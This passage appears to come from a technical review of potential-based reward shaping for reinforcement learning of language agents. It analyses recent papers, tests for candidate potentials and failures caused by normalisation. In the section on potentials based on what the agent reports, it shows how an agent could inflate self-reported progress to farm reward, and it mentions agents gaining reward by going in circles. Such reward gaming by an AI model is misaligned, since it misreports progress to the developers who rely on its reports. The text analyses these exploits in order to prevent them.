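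Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, go further and allow potentials that depend on any variables at all, including earlier training episodes. They were interested in intrinsic motivation, rewards that encourage an agent to explore, for instance by paying it to visit states that surprise it. Their condition concerns the two terms left after the cancellation. At every turn t, the expected value of

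γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

must not depend on the action the agent takes on that turn. Setting the final potential to zero and fixing Φₜ before the agent acts is one way to satisfy the condition. The two terms may also each depend on the action if the effects cancel.

Forbes and colleagues observe that almost any bonus already has the potential-based form on every turn except the last. If γ equals 1 and the agent receives 0.1 for each of three useful searches, a potential that rises by 0.1 after each search produces the same rewards, and the 0.3 total must then be subtracted on the last turn. They use this to convert existing bonuses to the potential-based form, provided that the bonuses don't depend on the agent's future actions. In two small grid environments, the method stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy, and it sped up training in some cases.

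### Potentials based on what the agent reports

The requirement that the current action not change Φₜ matters when developers ask the agent to estimate its own progress. Suppose the starting potential is a number the agent writes at the start of its first turn. By writing 0 instead of 0.20, the agent raises its shaped return from 0.80 to 1.00 without doing anything differently in the code. If it can also revise the number at the start of every turn, it can claim to be 10 per cent done when each turn starts and 90 per cent done when it ends, and earn 0.80 every turn.

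Basing the potential on the agent's own report does not change the best policy if the report enters the history after the action and the program gives it the same value when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Whatever the agent gains by exaggerating is subtracted at the end. Such a report can still mislead training for a long time, because the gain comes immediately and the subtraction comes much later. Test results and other records that the agent can't write itself are safer to use for the potential.

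A similar mistake appears in published work on potentials Φ(s, a), which rate an action as well as a state. With these potentials, the quantity subtracted from Q differs between actions, so the agent has to add it back when choosing an action. One method, which learned the potential from an expert's advice during training, was claimed to need no correction if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this claim was false and that advice could lead the agent to a worse policy. The original experiments had used only good advice, which couldn't reveal the fault. To test an implementation for policy invariance, developers should also give it misleading potentials on a small task with a known solution and check that training still finds that solution.

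### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as adding Φ to its initial Q-values. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action, and corrects an entry after each step. The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts with the table Q₀, while the other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀ + Φ.

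After each step, both learners correct the same table entry by the same amount. The first learner's shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error, and the second learner's starting values add the same quantity. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. If the learners choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as nearly all methods do, they behave identically. For a table of discrete states, Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the starting Q-values to the potentials and leaving the rewards unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence fails when potentials change over time, because the starting values are set before those changes occur.

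Language agents don't have such tables, but the same algebra applies to a critic. If a critic predicts 0 everywhere at first, its error on a shaped step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An unshaped critic whose predictions start at Φ makes the same error as a shaped critic whose predictions start at zero. Once the shaped critic has learned the correct values, V(s) − Φ(s), the potentials cancel and the error becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s), the same as without shaping. When training uses a critic, a fixed potential therefore helps mainly while the critic's predictions are still poor.

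The ideal potential is therefore Φ = V*, where V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy. With this potential, the best achievable shaped return is 0 from every state. The best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent that considered only its next reward would act correctly. Parr illustrates the gain with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the states that can follow it. With this potential, it finishes in a single pass. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) also identifies V* as the most efficient potential for credit assignment.

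Developers who knew V* could use it to find the best actions and would have little need for training, so in practice they have to approximate it, for example from test results or with a learned model. The potentials in the repair episode are a rough approximation. If they equalled V*, no action could have a positive shaped reward on average, so the +0.35 for finding the bug means either that the agent was lucky or that the potential of 0.25 before the third turn was too low.

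### What the guarantee leaves open

Policy invariance preserves the order of policies by expected return, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds a good one quickly, and a poor potential can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites results on tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible. If the starting Q-values are below the true ones, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial. Since a potential acts like a set of starting values, it can cause the same delay. Parr calls the damage limited because the best policy is unchanged, but that is little help to a developer who can run only a few thousand episodes.

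A shaping reward can also preserve the best policy without speeding up learning. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the faulty advice method, it preserved the best policy but no longer learned faster from good advice. They proposed another approach, in which the advice directly biases the agent's choices at the start of training and the bias gradually falls to zero. For language agents, the clearest case arises when developers add all of an episode's shaping rewards into one score for GRPO. The four repair scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 each fall by 0.20, to 0.80, −0.20, −0.20 and 0.80. The advantages therefore remain +1 and −1, and a group in which every attempt fails still gives no gradient.

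If the algorithm instead uses the rewards turn by turn, the potential can help or hurt training. Suppose the potential rates an edit at 0.90 when the edit always fails. With λ = 0 and a critic that still predicts 0 everywhere, the fourth turn receives an advantage of +0.30 and the submission receives −0.90. The model becomes more likely to make the bad edit and less likely to submit. Over enough episodes, the critic learns to predict −0.90 for the state after the edit, and the fourth turn's advantage becomes negative. The theorem guarantees that the objective favours this correction, but a run may stop or collapse before the critic learns it.

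The proof also assumes that the algorithm maximises the discounted sum of the original and shaping rewards. Real training only approximates this because of clipping, a critic with limited accuracy and a small number of episodes. Normalising rewards separately for each turn can change the objective itself.

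## Choosing the potential function

The theorem holds for any potential, so developers can choose the one that guides training best. Nobody knows the ideal potential, V*, before training, so developers approximate it with information they have, such as a list of subgoals or the correct answer to a question.

| Potential | What it requires | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subgoals reached | A list of subgoals and a reliable check for each | Running the checks after every turn |
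| Predicted probability of success | An outcome checker, plus restorable states or a trained predictor | Several continuations per state, or a second model |
| Likelihood of the correct answer | The correct answer | Scoring the answer after every turn, without generating text |
| A language model's progress score | A readable description of the state | One model call per state |
| Agreement with the agent's other answers | Several episodes per task and answers short enough to compare | Grouping the answers, then scoring them after every turn |

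### Share of subgoals reached

The simplest potential is the number of subgoals reached divided by the total. For code repair, a program could run the test suite after each turn and use the share of tests that pass. This number misses any progress between subgoals. If eight of ten tests pass in the broken repository, the potential stays at 0.8 for the first three turns of the repair episode and rises only with the edit, so finding the bug earns no shaping reward. Developers could add opening the faulty file as a subgoal, but they would have to know in advance where the bug is, and the potential would be too low for an agent that finds a different valid fix.

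A language model can write the subgoals, but someone has to check them. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The model's plans covered 54.8 per cent of the subgoals in hand-written reference plans. The model's plans averaged eight subgoals each, about five of which matched nothing in the reference plans.

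When the researchers then trained an agent on a task with a key and a locked door, their program never marked a subgoal as done, because it looked for phrases such as "unlock the door" while the plans contained steps like "Turn left to face east again". A potential that counted the subgoals marked as done would have stayed at zero for the whole run.

### Predicted probability of success

Developers can also estimate the chance of success directly by restoring a state, running the agent from it several times, and measuring the share of runs that succeed. If the estimate were exact and γ were 1, the average shaped reward for a turn would equal that turn's advantage under the current policy.

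The estimate is noisy with few continuations. From a state with a true success rate of 0.5, eight continuations give a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. That is larger than the change in potential on either of the first two turns of the repair episode. Scoring the four states between its five turns would also take 32 extra partial episodes. A trained predictor avoids the continuations but, like a critic, makes its own errors.

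*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that takes less compute for mathematics problems. It cuts a solution into segments at points where the model is unsure of the next token, makes the model answer immediately in at most 16 tokens, and repeats this to get the share of correct answers. This measures whether the model could answer now rather than whether it will eventually succeed. A repair agent that has just found the bug is likely to succeed, but it would fail if it had to submit at once, so its potential would stay near zero until it edited the code.

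The advantage of segment k in SHAPE is

Aₖ = R + α · [ γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ) ]

with α = 0.3. The factor γₖ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer, while the outcome R carries no discount. This is a mismatch between discount factors, and it means that the potentials no longer cancel. Each segment costs α(1 − γₖ)Φ(sₖ₊₁), which comes to 0.027 for a very long segment that ends at a potential of 0.9. The charge is deliberate. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it alters the best policy, and they prove that correct solutions of any length still earn more in total than incorrect ones.

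SHAPE also credits each segment with its own change in potential and ignores later changes. This would be sound if the potential were the true probability of success. When the potential is estimated from forced answers, this favours segments that make an early answer possible over preparation that helps only later.

On five mathematics benchmarks, SHAPE raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1 per cent with GRPO to 54.7 per cent, and cut the average solution from 6,111 tokens to 4,165. MRT, an earlier method with the same kind of potential but no length-dependent discount, reached 51.9 per cent with 4,632 tokens, about three quarters of SHAPE's reduction in length.

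### Likelihood of the correct answer

When the training data include the correct answer, the potential can be the probability that a model would give that answer after reading the episode so far. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference, used this potential to train search agents:

Φ(S) = log Σₘ p(A⁽ᵐ⁾ | S)

Here S is everything in the episode up to the end of a turn, and the sum is over all acceptable answers A⁽ᵐ⁾. The probabilities come from a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the model in training that the researchers replace with a newer copy every 200 training steps. Turn k earns

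Δₖ = α · [ Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁) ]

If a search raises the teacher's probability of a correct answer from 5 to 40 per cent, the potential rises by log 8, or about 2.08. With α = 0.1, the turn receives a shaping reward of 0.21. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent gives the same reward, although the agent's chance of success barely changes.

The agents could search a copy of Wikipedia up to four times per question. Xie and colleagues trained them on two question sets with PPO, using γ = 1 and λ = 1, and tested them on seven, measuring exact match, the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, TIPS averaged 41.7, against 37.3 for PPO without shaping and 28.5 for GRPO, which collapsed during training. Most of the gain over PPO came from three question sets that require combining several facts: HotpotQA rose from 34.5 to 43.0,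 2WikiMultiHopQA from 32.9 to 43.0 and MuSiQue from 8.9 to 17.1. None of the other four rose by more than 1.5 points. Across five models, TIPS improved exact match over PPO by 7 to 34 per cent in relative terms. TIPS's scoring added about 12 per cent to the computation and, in the two models timed, made each training step 16 to 18 per cent longer.

The gains depended on the size of the turn reward. When Xie and colleagues kept its average between 0.05 and 0.3, against an outcome reward of 1, all three models they tested improved by at least 7 per cent over PPO. Below that range, there was almost no gain and one run crashed. Above it, the changes were −3.4, 0 and +3.1 per cent. Refreshing the teacher about every 200 steps worked best, and keeping the same teacher for all 500 steps gave a smaller gain.

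The choice of teacher had a much larger effect. The researchers replaced the frozen copy first with a Qwen3 model already trained with TIPS, and then with Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows average exact match. The 4-billion-parameter model's PPO score was calculated from the reported percentage gains.

| Model in training | PPO, no shaping | Own copy as teacher | Qwen3 4B as teacher | Llama 3.1 8B as teacher |
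|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.1 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

With either outside teacher, the 7-billion-parameter model's final score was about a fifth lower than with unshaped PPO, and 28 to 30 per cent lower than with a copy of itself as the teacher. In theory, the best policy is the same in all of these runs. The Qwen3 teacher was also the stronger model, scoring 48.4 on the same questions. Xie and colleagues conclude that the teacher has to resemble the model in training, because evidence that makes an answer likely for one model may not help another produce it.

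That explanation is plausible, since policy invariance doesn't guarantee that 500 steps of training will find a good policy. At λ = 1, the potential acts only as a baseline, which the critic has to learn to predict. Any part of another model's likelihoods that the critic can't predict remains as noise.

However, the objective may also have changed. The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of every episode, which Xie and colleagues say "can always be enforced by subtracting a constant". Subtracting one constant can't do this when episodes end at different potentials. The paper's code outline uses plain differences throughout and never sets the final potential to zero. If the training code did the same, the agents also earned reward for ending in a state that the teacher rated highly, so each teacher defined a different objective. Repeating the comparison with the final potential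 set to zero would distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Whether IGPO meets the theorem's conditions

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, use a similar signal with GRPO. Their method, IGPO, takes the log-probability of the reference answer under the current model, averaged over the answer's L tokens:

gₜ = (1/L) · Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | history after turn t, earlier answer tokens)

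Every turn except the last receives the information gain gₜ − gₜ₋₁ as its reward. The last turn, in which the agent answers, receives the outcome reward, which scores word overlap with the reference answer. IGPO normalizes the information gains and the outcome rewards separately, subtracting the group's mean for each type and dividing by its standard deviation. It then weights each turn by the sum of that turn's normalized reward and all later ones.

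The information gain is a difference of potentials with an implicit discount factor of 1, the same as in the experiments. But the reward at the answer turn does not subtract the last potential. Before normalisation, the gains over an episode of T turns therefore add up to g at turn T − 1 minus g₀, so the agent earns reward for making the reference answer likely, whatever it then answers.

Subtracting the mean causes a second distortion by adding the same constant to the reward for every search turn. If the average gain in a group is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a search that gains nothing receives −0.8, which encourages the agent to answer sooner. If the average gain is negative, the same search receives a positive reward. To restore the guarantee, developers could subtract the last potential on the answer turn and scale the gains by a fixed constant without subtracting their mean.

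An experiment in the paper confirms that information gain is a goal in its own right. If the potentials cancelled completely, shaping rewards alone would give every policy the same return, and the model would have nothing to learn from. But the 7-billion-parameter model trained on information gain alone averaged 53.5 on the word-overlap score, slightly above the 51.9 it averaged when trained on outcomes alone. Training on both rewards raised the average to 60.2. The additional goal clearly helped on these questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will help on others.

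IGPO scores every turn in a single pass. To do this, Wang and colleagues append one copy of the answer per turn to the finished episode and restrict what each copy can attend to. They found that this lengthened a training step by less than 0.02 per cent.

#### How likelihoods mislead

A likelihood potential depends on the reference answer being the only good one. Wang and colleagues found a training question that asked only who wrote "Childhood". The agent returned Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name, but the reference answer was someone else, and the search received a reward of −0.81. Code repair has this problem on almost every task, since many different patches can pass the same tests.

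A search can receive a negative reward even when it finds the reference answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a well-aimed query returned the correct answer, "Watchmen", but its reward was slightly negative, possibly because of noise.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) compares the answer's likelihood given the real search results with its likelihood given random documents. The rewards don't cancel, because they aren't differences between successive states, but the paper documents other faults in likelihood signals. Good queries about facts the model already knew could score slightly below zero, and with full penalties for negative scores, the model could stop searching altogether. *IG-Search* therefore ignores values smaller than 0.5 in magnitude and multiplies the remaining negative ones by 0.1.

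Shrinking only the negative changes in a potential-based reward would let the agent gain reward by going in circles, as the bicycle agent did. A variant of TIPS rewarded a turn only if it raised the likelihood above its previous maximum in the episode. This variant averaged 35.2, less than PPO without shaping.

### A language model's progress score

A language model can also read a description of the state and rate the agent's progress from 0 to 1. This requires no reference answer, but a training step with 512 episodes of 50 turns would need more than 25,000 model calls.

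In the framework that Hounwanou and colleagues propose, the model rates progress towards the current subgoal g, and the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They argue that the ratings can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy, which is true in their setting as long as the subgoal stays the same. When the program moves on to a new subgoal g′, the next turn subtracts Φ(s′, g′) although the agent received Φ(s′, g), so the two don't cancel. Suppose γ is 1 and the repair agent completes "find the bug" with a rating of 1.0, while the next subgoal, "fix the bug", starts at 0.1. The agent permanently keeps the difference of 0.9. The framework therefore rewards the agent for completing subgoals, including useless ones that the planner happened to list. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would correct this.

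The researchers checked their claim on a task with three states, where the best policy stayed the same under four different potentials. That task had no subgoals to switch between, so it couldn't reveal the fault. The task's final state also kept its potential instead of having it set to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71, whereas a final potential of zero would give −0.10. They switched shaping off in their only full training run because the model was too slow, so the paper provides no evidence on whether the ratings speed up learning.

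Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, meet the theorem's conditions more carefully. They show a small vision-language model, which reads both images and text, two pictures of a simulated robot task and ask which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score r(s) that agrees with these choices, and the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 · sigmoid(r(s)), or 0 if the episode has ended

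where the sigmoid function squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the agent gains at least 0.1 on that step even after losing its potential. Whenever the scores change, the program recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored experience. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning even with imperfect labels, and the size of the gain was linked to how accurate the labels were. The same method could work for language agents if a model compared two partial transcripts of one task.

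Scoring turns separately has a weaker record. Xie and colleagues had a language model grade each search for correctness, efficiency and clarity, and added the grades to GRPO. Average exact match was 28.2 with the grades and 28.5 without them. These grades were not differences of potentials, so the result is only indirect evidence about progress scores.

### Agreement among the agent's own answers

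Without a correct answer, developers can compare the agent's attempts with one another. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, run several episodes per question and group the final answers by meaning. Each group c gets a weight q(c), which depends on how many episodes ended with that answer and how well the search results support it. For an episode whose answer falls in group c, the potential is

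Φ = q(c) · log p(c | history)

where p(c | history) is the model's average probability of giving a few sample answers from the group. Turns earn the changes in this potential, and the last turn also earns q(c). The method, SIOP, gives the two rewards equal weight.

SIOP's gains were modest. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 36.0 per cent exact match on seven question sets, compared with 35.3 for EMPO, which rewards whole episodes for agreement, and 37.1 for GRPO with access to the correct answers. Without the turn rewards, SIOP's average fell to 34.6. Rewarding agreement also reinforces wrong answers when most attempts share the same mistake. Hu and colleagues adjust the weights for evidence to counter this, but misleading search results can support a wrong answer too.

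SIOP doesn't satisfy the theorem, although Hu and colleagues describe its reward as potential-based. The group c is known only after the episode ends, so the potential at the start depends on what the agent does later. Suppose answer A has a weight of 0.6 and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during an episode, while answer B has a weight of 0.2 and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The turn rewards total 0.6 × log 1.8 = 0.35 for A and 0.2 × log 90 = 0.90 for B. Even after the reward on the last turn is included, B earns 0.55 and A earns 0.48, although B has less support, because B's probability started lower.

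Summing q(c) · log p(c | history) over all groups would remove most of this dependence, but would require scoring every group after every turn. The weights q(c) should then come only from the other episodes, and the potential still has to be zero at the end of the episode.

### Testing a potential before training

Developers can test a candidate potential function on saved episodes before training with it. The most informative test compares the potential at each state with how often the agent succeeds from there. Developers run the starting agent, save 100 states from different turns, and run 20 continuations from each. If a continuation uses 50,000 tokens, this takes 100 million tokens, about as many as two training steps of 512 episodes at 100,000 tokens each. If the environment can't restore states, developers can use the final outcome of each original episode instead, but this measure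 is much noisier and requires more states.

The potential has to correlate with success within each task, because it can look accurate just by being higher on easy tasks. In *CIGPO* (2026), which trains search agents on information gain, the total gain averaged 4.06 in episodes with correct answers and 2.10 in correctly formatted episodes with wrong answers. According to the paper, this difference may reflect easier questions. Developers should also compare states from the same turn, since a potential that only counts turns may correlate with success.

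Rewards depend on changes in the potential, so it isn't enough for the potential to correlate well with the success rate overall. On turns where the measured success rate clearly rises or falls, the potential should move in the same direction. Reading the turns with the largest positive and negative rewards helps find faults such as the "Childhood" question. Counting the turns on which the potential doesn't change would have exposed the problem with the MiniGrid subgoals within minutes.

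Developers can test a potential that comes from a language model by adding text that makes no difference to the task, such as a repeated search result or a false statement that the bug is fixed. The potential should hardly change.

Another test checks the code rather than the potential. Developers run logged episodes, including those that hit the turn limit, through the training code with any normalisation applied, and add up the shaping rewards in each episode. With γ = 1, each total must equal −Φ(s₀) times a scale factor that is the same for every episode of a task. IGPO and SIOP would fail this test, as would the subgoal framework whenever a switch leaves a remainder.

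Finally, a short pilot run shows how large the rewards are. Xie and colleagues aim for an average of about 0.2 per turn when success earns 1. Repeating the correlation test partway through training is worthwhile, because by then the agent will reach states that the first sample didn't contain.

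## Putting a shaping reward into the training algorithm

A shaping reward affects the model only through the advantages, which algorithms compute in different ways, so the same rewards can have no effect in one training run and ruin the model in another. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO's single advantage per episode from the assumption that the only reward arrives at the end. Intermediate rewards break that assumption, so GRPO's formula doesn't specify where to add them.

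### Adding everything into one episode score

The simplest implementation adds up all of an episode's rewards and gives GRPO the total. As the four repair scores showed, a correct potential then has no effect. Every episode in a group starts from the same prompt, so every total shifts by −Φ(s₀), and the group mean shifts with it:

[Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)] − [mean(R) − Φ(s₀)] = Rᵢ − mean(R)

The standard deviation doesn't change either. The developers pay to score every turn and get the same updates as before.

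If the advantages change, the cancellation has failed. One cause is a mismatched discount factor. GRPO sums rewards without discounting them, so the shaping reward has to use γ = 1.

A final potential above zero also remains in the score after episodes are compared within a group. *PhysEDA* (2026), a method for chip design, starts every episode from the same empty layout, so subtracting the baseline removes the starting potential. The final layout depends on the agent's actions, so its potential stays in the score. Even the starting potential may not cancel fully if a language model rates the same prompt once per episode and gives a slightly different number each time. Scoring the prompt once and reusing the result for the whole group avoids this.

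### Using the return from each turn

An algorithm can instead weight each turn by the sum of the rewards from that turn onward. With γ = 1, the potential then acts only as a baseline, as in the last column of the shaped repair episode. It changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not the expected gradient.

How much it helps depends on its accuracy. If the agent succeeds with probability p from a given state and the weight is R − b, the average squared weight is

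p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

and the noise grows roughly in proportion. Suppose the repair agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing when it is about to submit. With the group mean of 0.5 as the baseline, the average squared weight is 0.25. A potential of 0.9 lowers it to 0.09, and a badly wrong potential of 0.1 raises it to 0.73.

A trained critic already provides such a baseline, so at λ = 1 the potential helps only until the critic's predictions become accurate.

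### Using a critic with λ below 1

A critic trained on shaped rewards predicts the shaped return. If V̂ is its prediction, its error at each step is

δₜ = rₜ + γ[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + V̂(sₜ₊₁)] − [Φ(sₜ) + V̂(sₜ)]

The potential and the critic appear only as a sum, so together they act as a single estimate of how good the state is.

Schulman and colleagues arrive at the same formula by treating the critic itself as a potential. If Φ = V, the shaped reward on each step is exactly the critic's error δₜ. Generalized advantage estimation adds up these errors with a discount of γλ, so λ works as an extra discount on rewards that shaping has already moved closer to the actions responsible for them. They describe this with a response function:

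χ(l) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, aₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ]

The response is how much an action changes the reward expected l steps later. When the repair agent finds the bug on its third turn, the unshaped response comes two turns later, when the tests run. With the policy's true value function as the potential, the whole response comes on the third turn, and the later shaped rewards average zero whatever the agent did on that turn. A steep discount then removes noise without removing any signal. A rough potential moves only part of the response to the third turn, so the discount also removes some signal.

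The next table applies λ = 0.5 and γ = 1 to the repair episode. The critic is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere.

| Turn | What the agent does | Tests pass, no shaping | Tests pass, with shaping | Tests fail, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the failing test | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Finds the bug | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Edits the code | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
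| 5 | Submits | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

Shaping gives the most credit to finding the bug, rather than to the submission, which would otherwise receive the most because it comes last. Finding the bug keeps a positive advantage even when the tests fail, whereas every advantage in the failed episode would be zero without shaping.

This finer credit is only as good as the potential. Let e(s) be the amount by which Φ + V̂ overestimates the policy's true value. With γ = 1, the error changes the advantage by

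−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · [ e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + … ]

The first term is fixed before the agent acts, so it serves as a baseline and doesn't bias the gradient. The bracketed terms do bias it, because they depend on where the action leads. If the potential rates an edit at 0.90 when the edit always fails, the edit's advantage is too high by 0.90 at λ = 0 and by 0.45 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the bias disappears but the noise is greatest. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 introduced too much bias for the agent to learn well, and that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

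### When dividing by the standard deviation takes over

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can make a tiny shaping reward as influential as the outcome. Suppose all four episodes of a task fail, and their shaping totals are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the advantages are

−1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34

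Making the shaping reward ten times smaller also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. A group with one success and three failures gives an advantage of +1.73 to the success and −0.58 to each failure, which is no stronger a signal overall. *TRiMS* (2026) notes that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to the group size.

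A correct potential can't produce this example, because it gives every failed episode the same total. Differences between those totals have to come from something that doesn't cancel, such as a final potential above zero, a retrieval bonus or a length penalty. Random scoring errors are enough to cause them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the normalised gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of a task's rewards.

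In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) shows how quickly the problem can ruin a model. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. Each answer earned 1 if it was correct and lost up to 0.3 for length, so when every answer to a question was wrong, the shortest one got the highest advantage. After 40 training steps, accuracy had fallen from about 71.5 per cent to an average of 8.0 per cent over four runs, and responses had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens.

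Many trainers discard groups whose scores are all the same, a practice introduced by DAPO. This protects the model only if the trainer checks the outcomes. Final accuracy averaged 4.0 per cent when Yu's filter checked the shaped scores, which let nearly all the all-fail groups through, and 75.4 per cent when it checked the outcomes. In verl, an open-source training library, a single setting determines which score the filter uses. Changing only that setting raised final accuracy from 16.0 to 76.3 per cent, in one run each.

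The damage also depends on which behaviour the small rewards favour. In single runs of 40 steps, accuracy did not collapse when the reward favoured longer answers or the correct format. Yu suggests that shaping is most dangerous when the shortcut destroys the answer, as extreme brevity does.

### Wang's prediction-reward experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies the same failure in agents that act over many turns. The paper lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished, and Wang preregistered predictions about their results before the runs were complete. In the main experiments, Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with up to 50 turns per episode.

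On every turn, the agent predicted a few features of the next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what happened and gave it a score Φₜ between 0 and 1. The shaping reward was

rₜ = 0.1 · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Over an episode, these rewards add up to 0.1 · (Φ_T − Φ₀), which is at most 0.1 in magnitude, compared with the 10 earned for success. The reward resembles potential-based shaping but departs from the theorem in two ways. The score depends on the agent's own predictions, so the potential changes with the policy. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end of the episode, so the agent gains by finishing in a state it can predict.

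The small total did not help, because the training software normalised over individual turns instead of episode totals. It pooled the turns of all four episodes in a group, up to 200 values, then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. Rewards that cancel over an episode still differ from turn to turn, so even rewards from a correct potential would vary within the pool. Pooling also allows more extreme advantages. The largest possible normalised value among n numbers is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four episodes and about 14 for 200 turns. In groups where every episode failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

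#### How the agents collapsed

All eleven runs that combined this reward with the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. The ALFWorld runs ended with perfect predictions and a success rate at or near zero. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for one that had not collapsed, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, the puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

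The collapse was self-reinforcing. As the agents became more predictable, they succeeded less often, which produced more all-fail groups in which only the small rewards differed. In the two runs where the share of all-fail groups was recorded, it rose to 100 per cent and stayed there.

Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, as expected from the arithmetic. Larger groups did not help either. The first evaluation with no successes came at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen. Once an agent had collapsed, training it for another 50 steps without the division did not restore its performance.

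#### Fixes and their scores

The table gives success rates on 140 ALFWorld games for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success, first seed | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Subtract mean, divide by standard deviation | 42.9% | 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Yes | Subtract mean, divide by standard deviation | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Yes | Subtract mean only | 52.9% | not run |
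| No | Subtract mean only | 57.9% | not run |
| Yes | As usual, but all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% | not run |
| Yes | Prediction reward normalised separately and capped | 27.9% | 32.1% |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no measurable gain. The agent scored 52.9 per cent with the reward and 57.9 per cent without it. Because the same reward caused no collapse without the division, its departures from the theorem can't explain the collapse on their own.

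Capping the separately normalised reward avoided the collapse but limited the agent's performance, because the division in the normalisation still stretched tiny differences up to the cap. Phasing out the reward early in training also avoided the collapse, but phasing it out more slowly did not. With the early phase-out, the agent reached 40.1 per cent success in the smaller validation runs during training, compared with 49.5 per cent for the matching baseline.

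Results with other algorithms fit the same explanation. GiGPO, which groups similar steps but still divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed. PPO, RLOO (which subtracts the average of the other episodes' scores) and REINFORCE++ (which normalises over the whole batch) did not. Each comparison used one seed.

On WebShop, the agent with the prediction reward and the usual division succeeded on 0.5 per cent of 200 shopping goals, compared with 60.0 per cent for the baseline. Without the division, it reached 57.5 per cent. WebShop gives partial scores, so groups seldom have identical outcomes, and the prediction reward can dominate when a group's scores are close together.

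#### The placebo controls

Wang also took the predictions out of the reward and used them as ordinary training text. An additional objective raised the probability of the model writing the correct prediction, while the reward stayed the same. To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, Wang replaced the correct ones with useless text.

| Additional training text | Success, first seed | Other seeds |
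|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7%, 48.6% |
| None, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6% | not run |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% | 57.9%, 52.1% |
| Correct predictions shuffled between turns | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Random vocabulary in the prediction format | 87.1% | not evaluated |
| Bare random words | 67.9% | not run |

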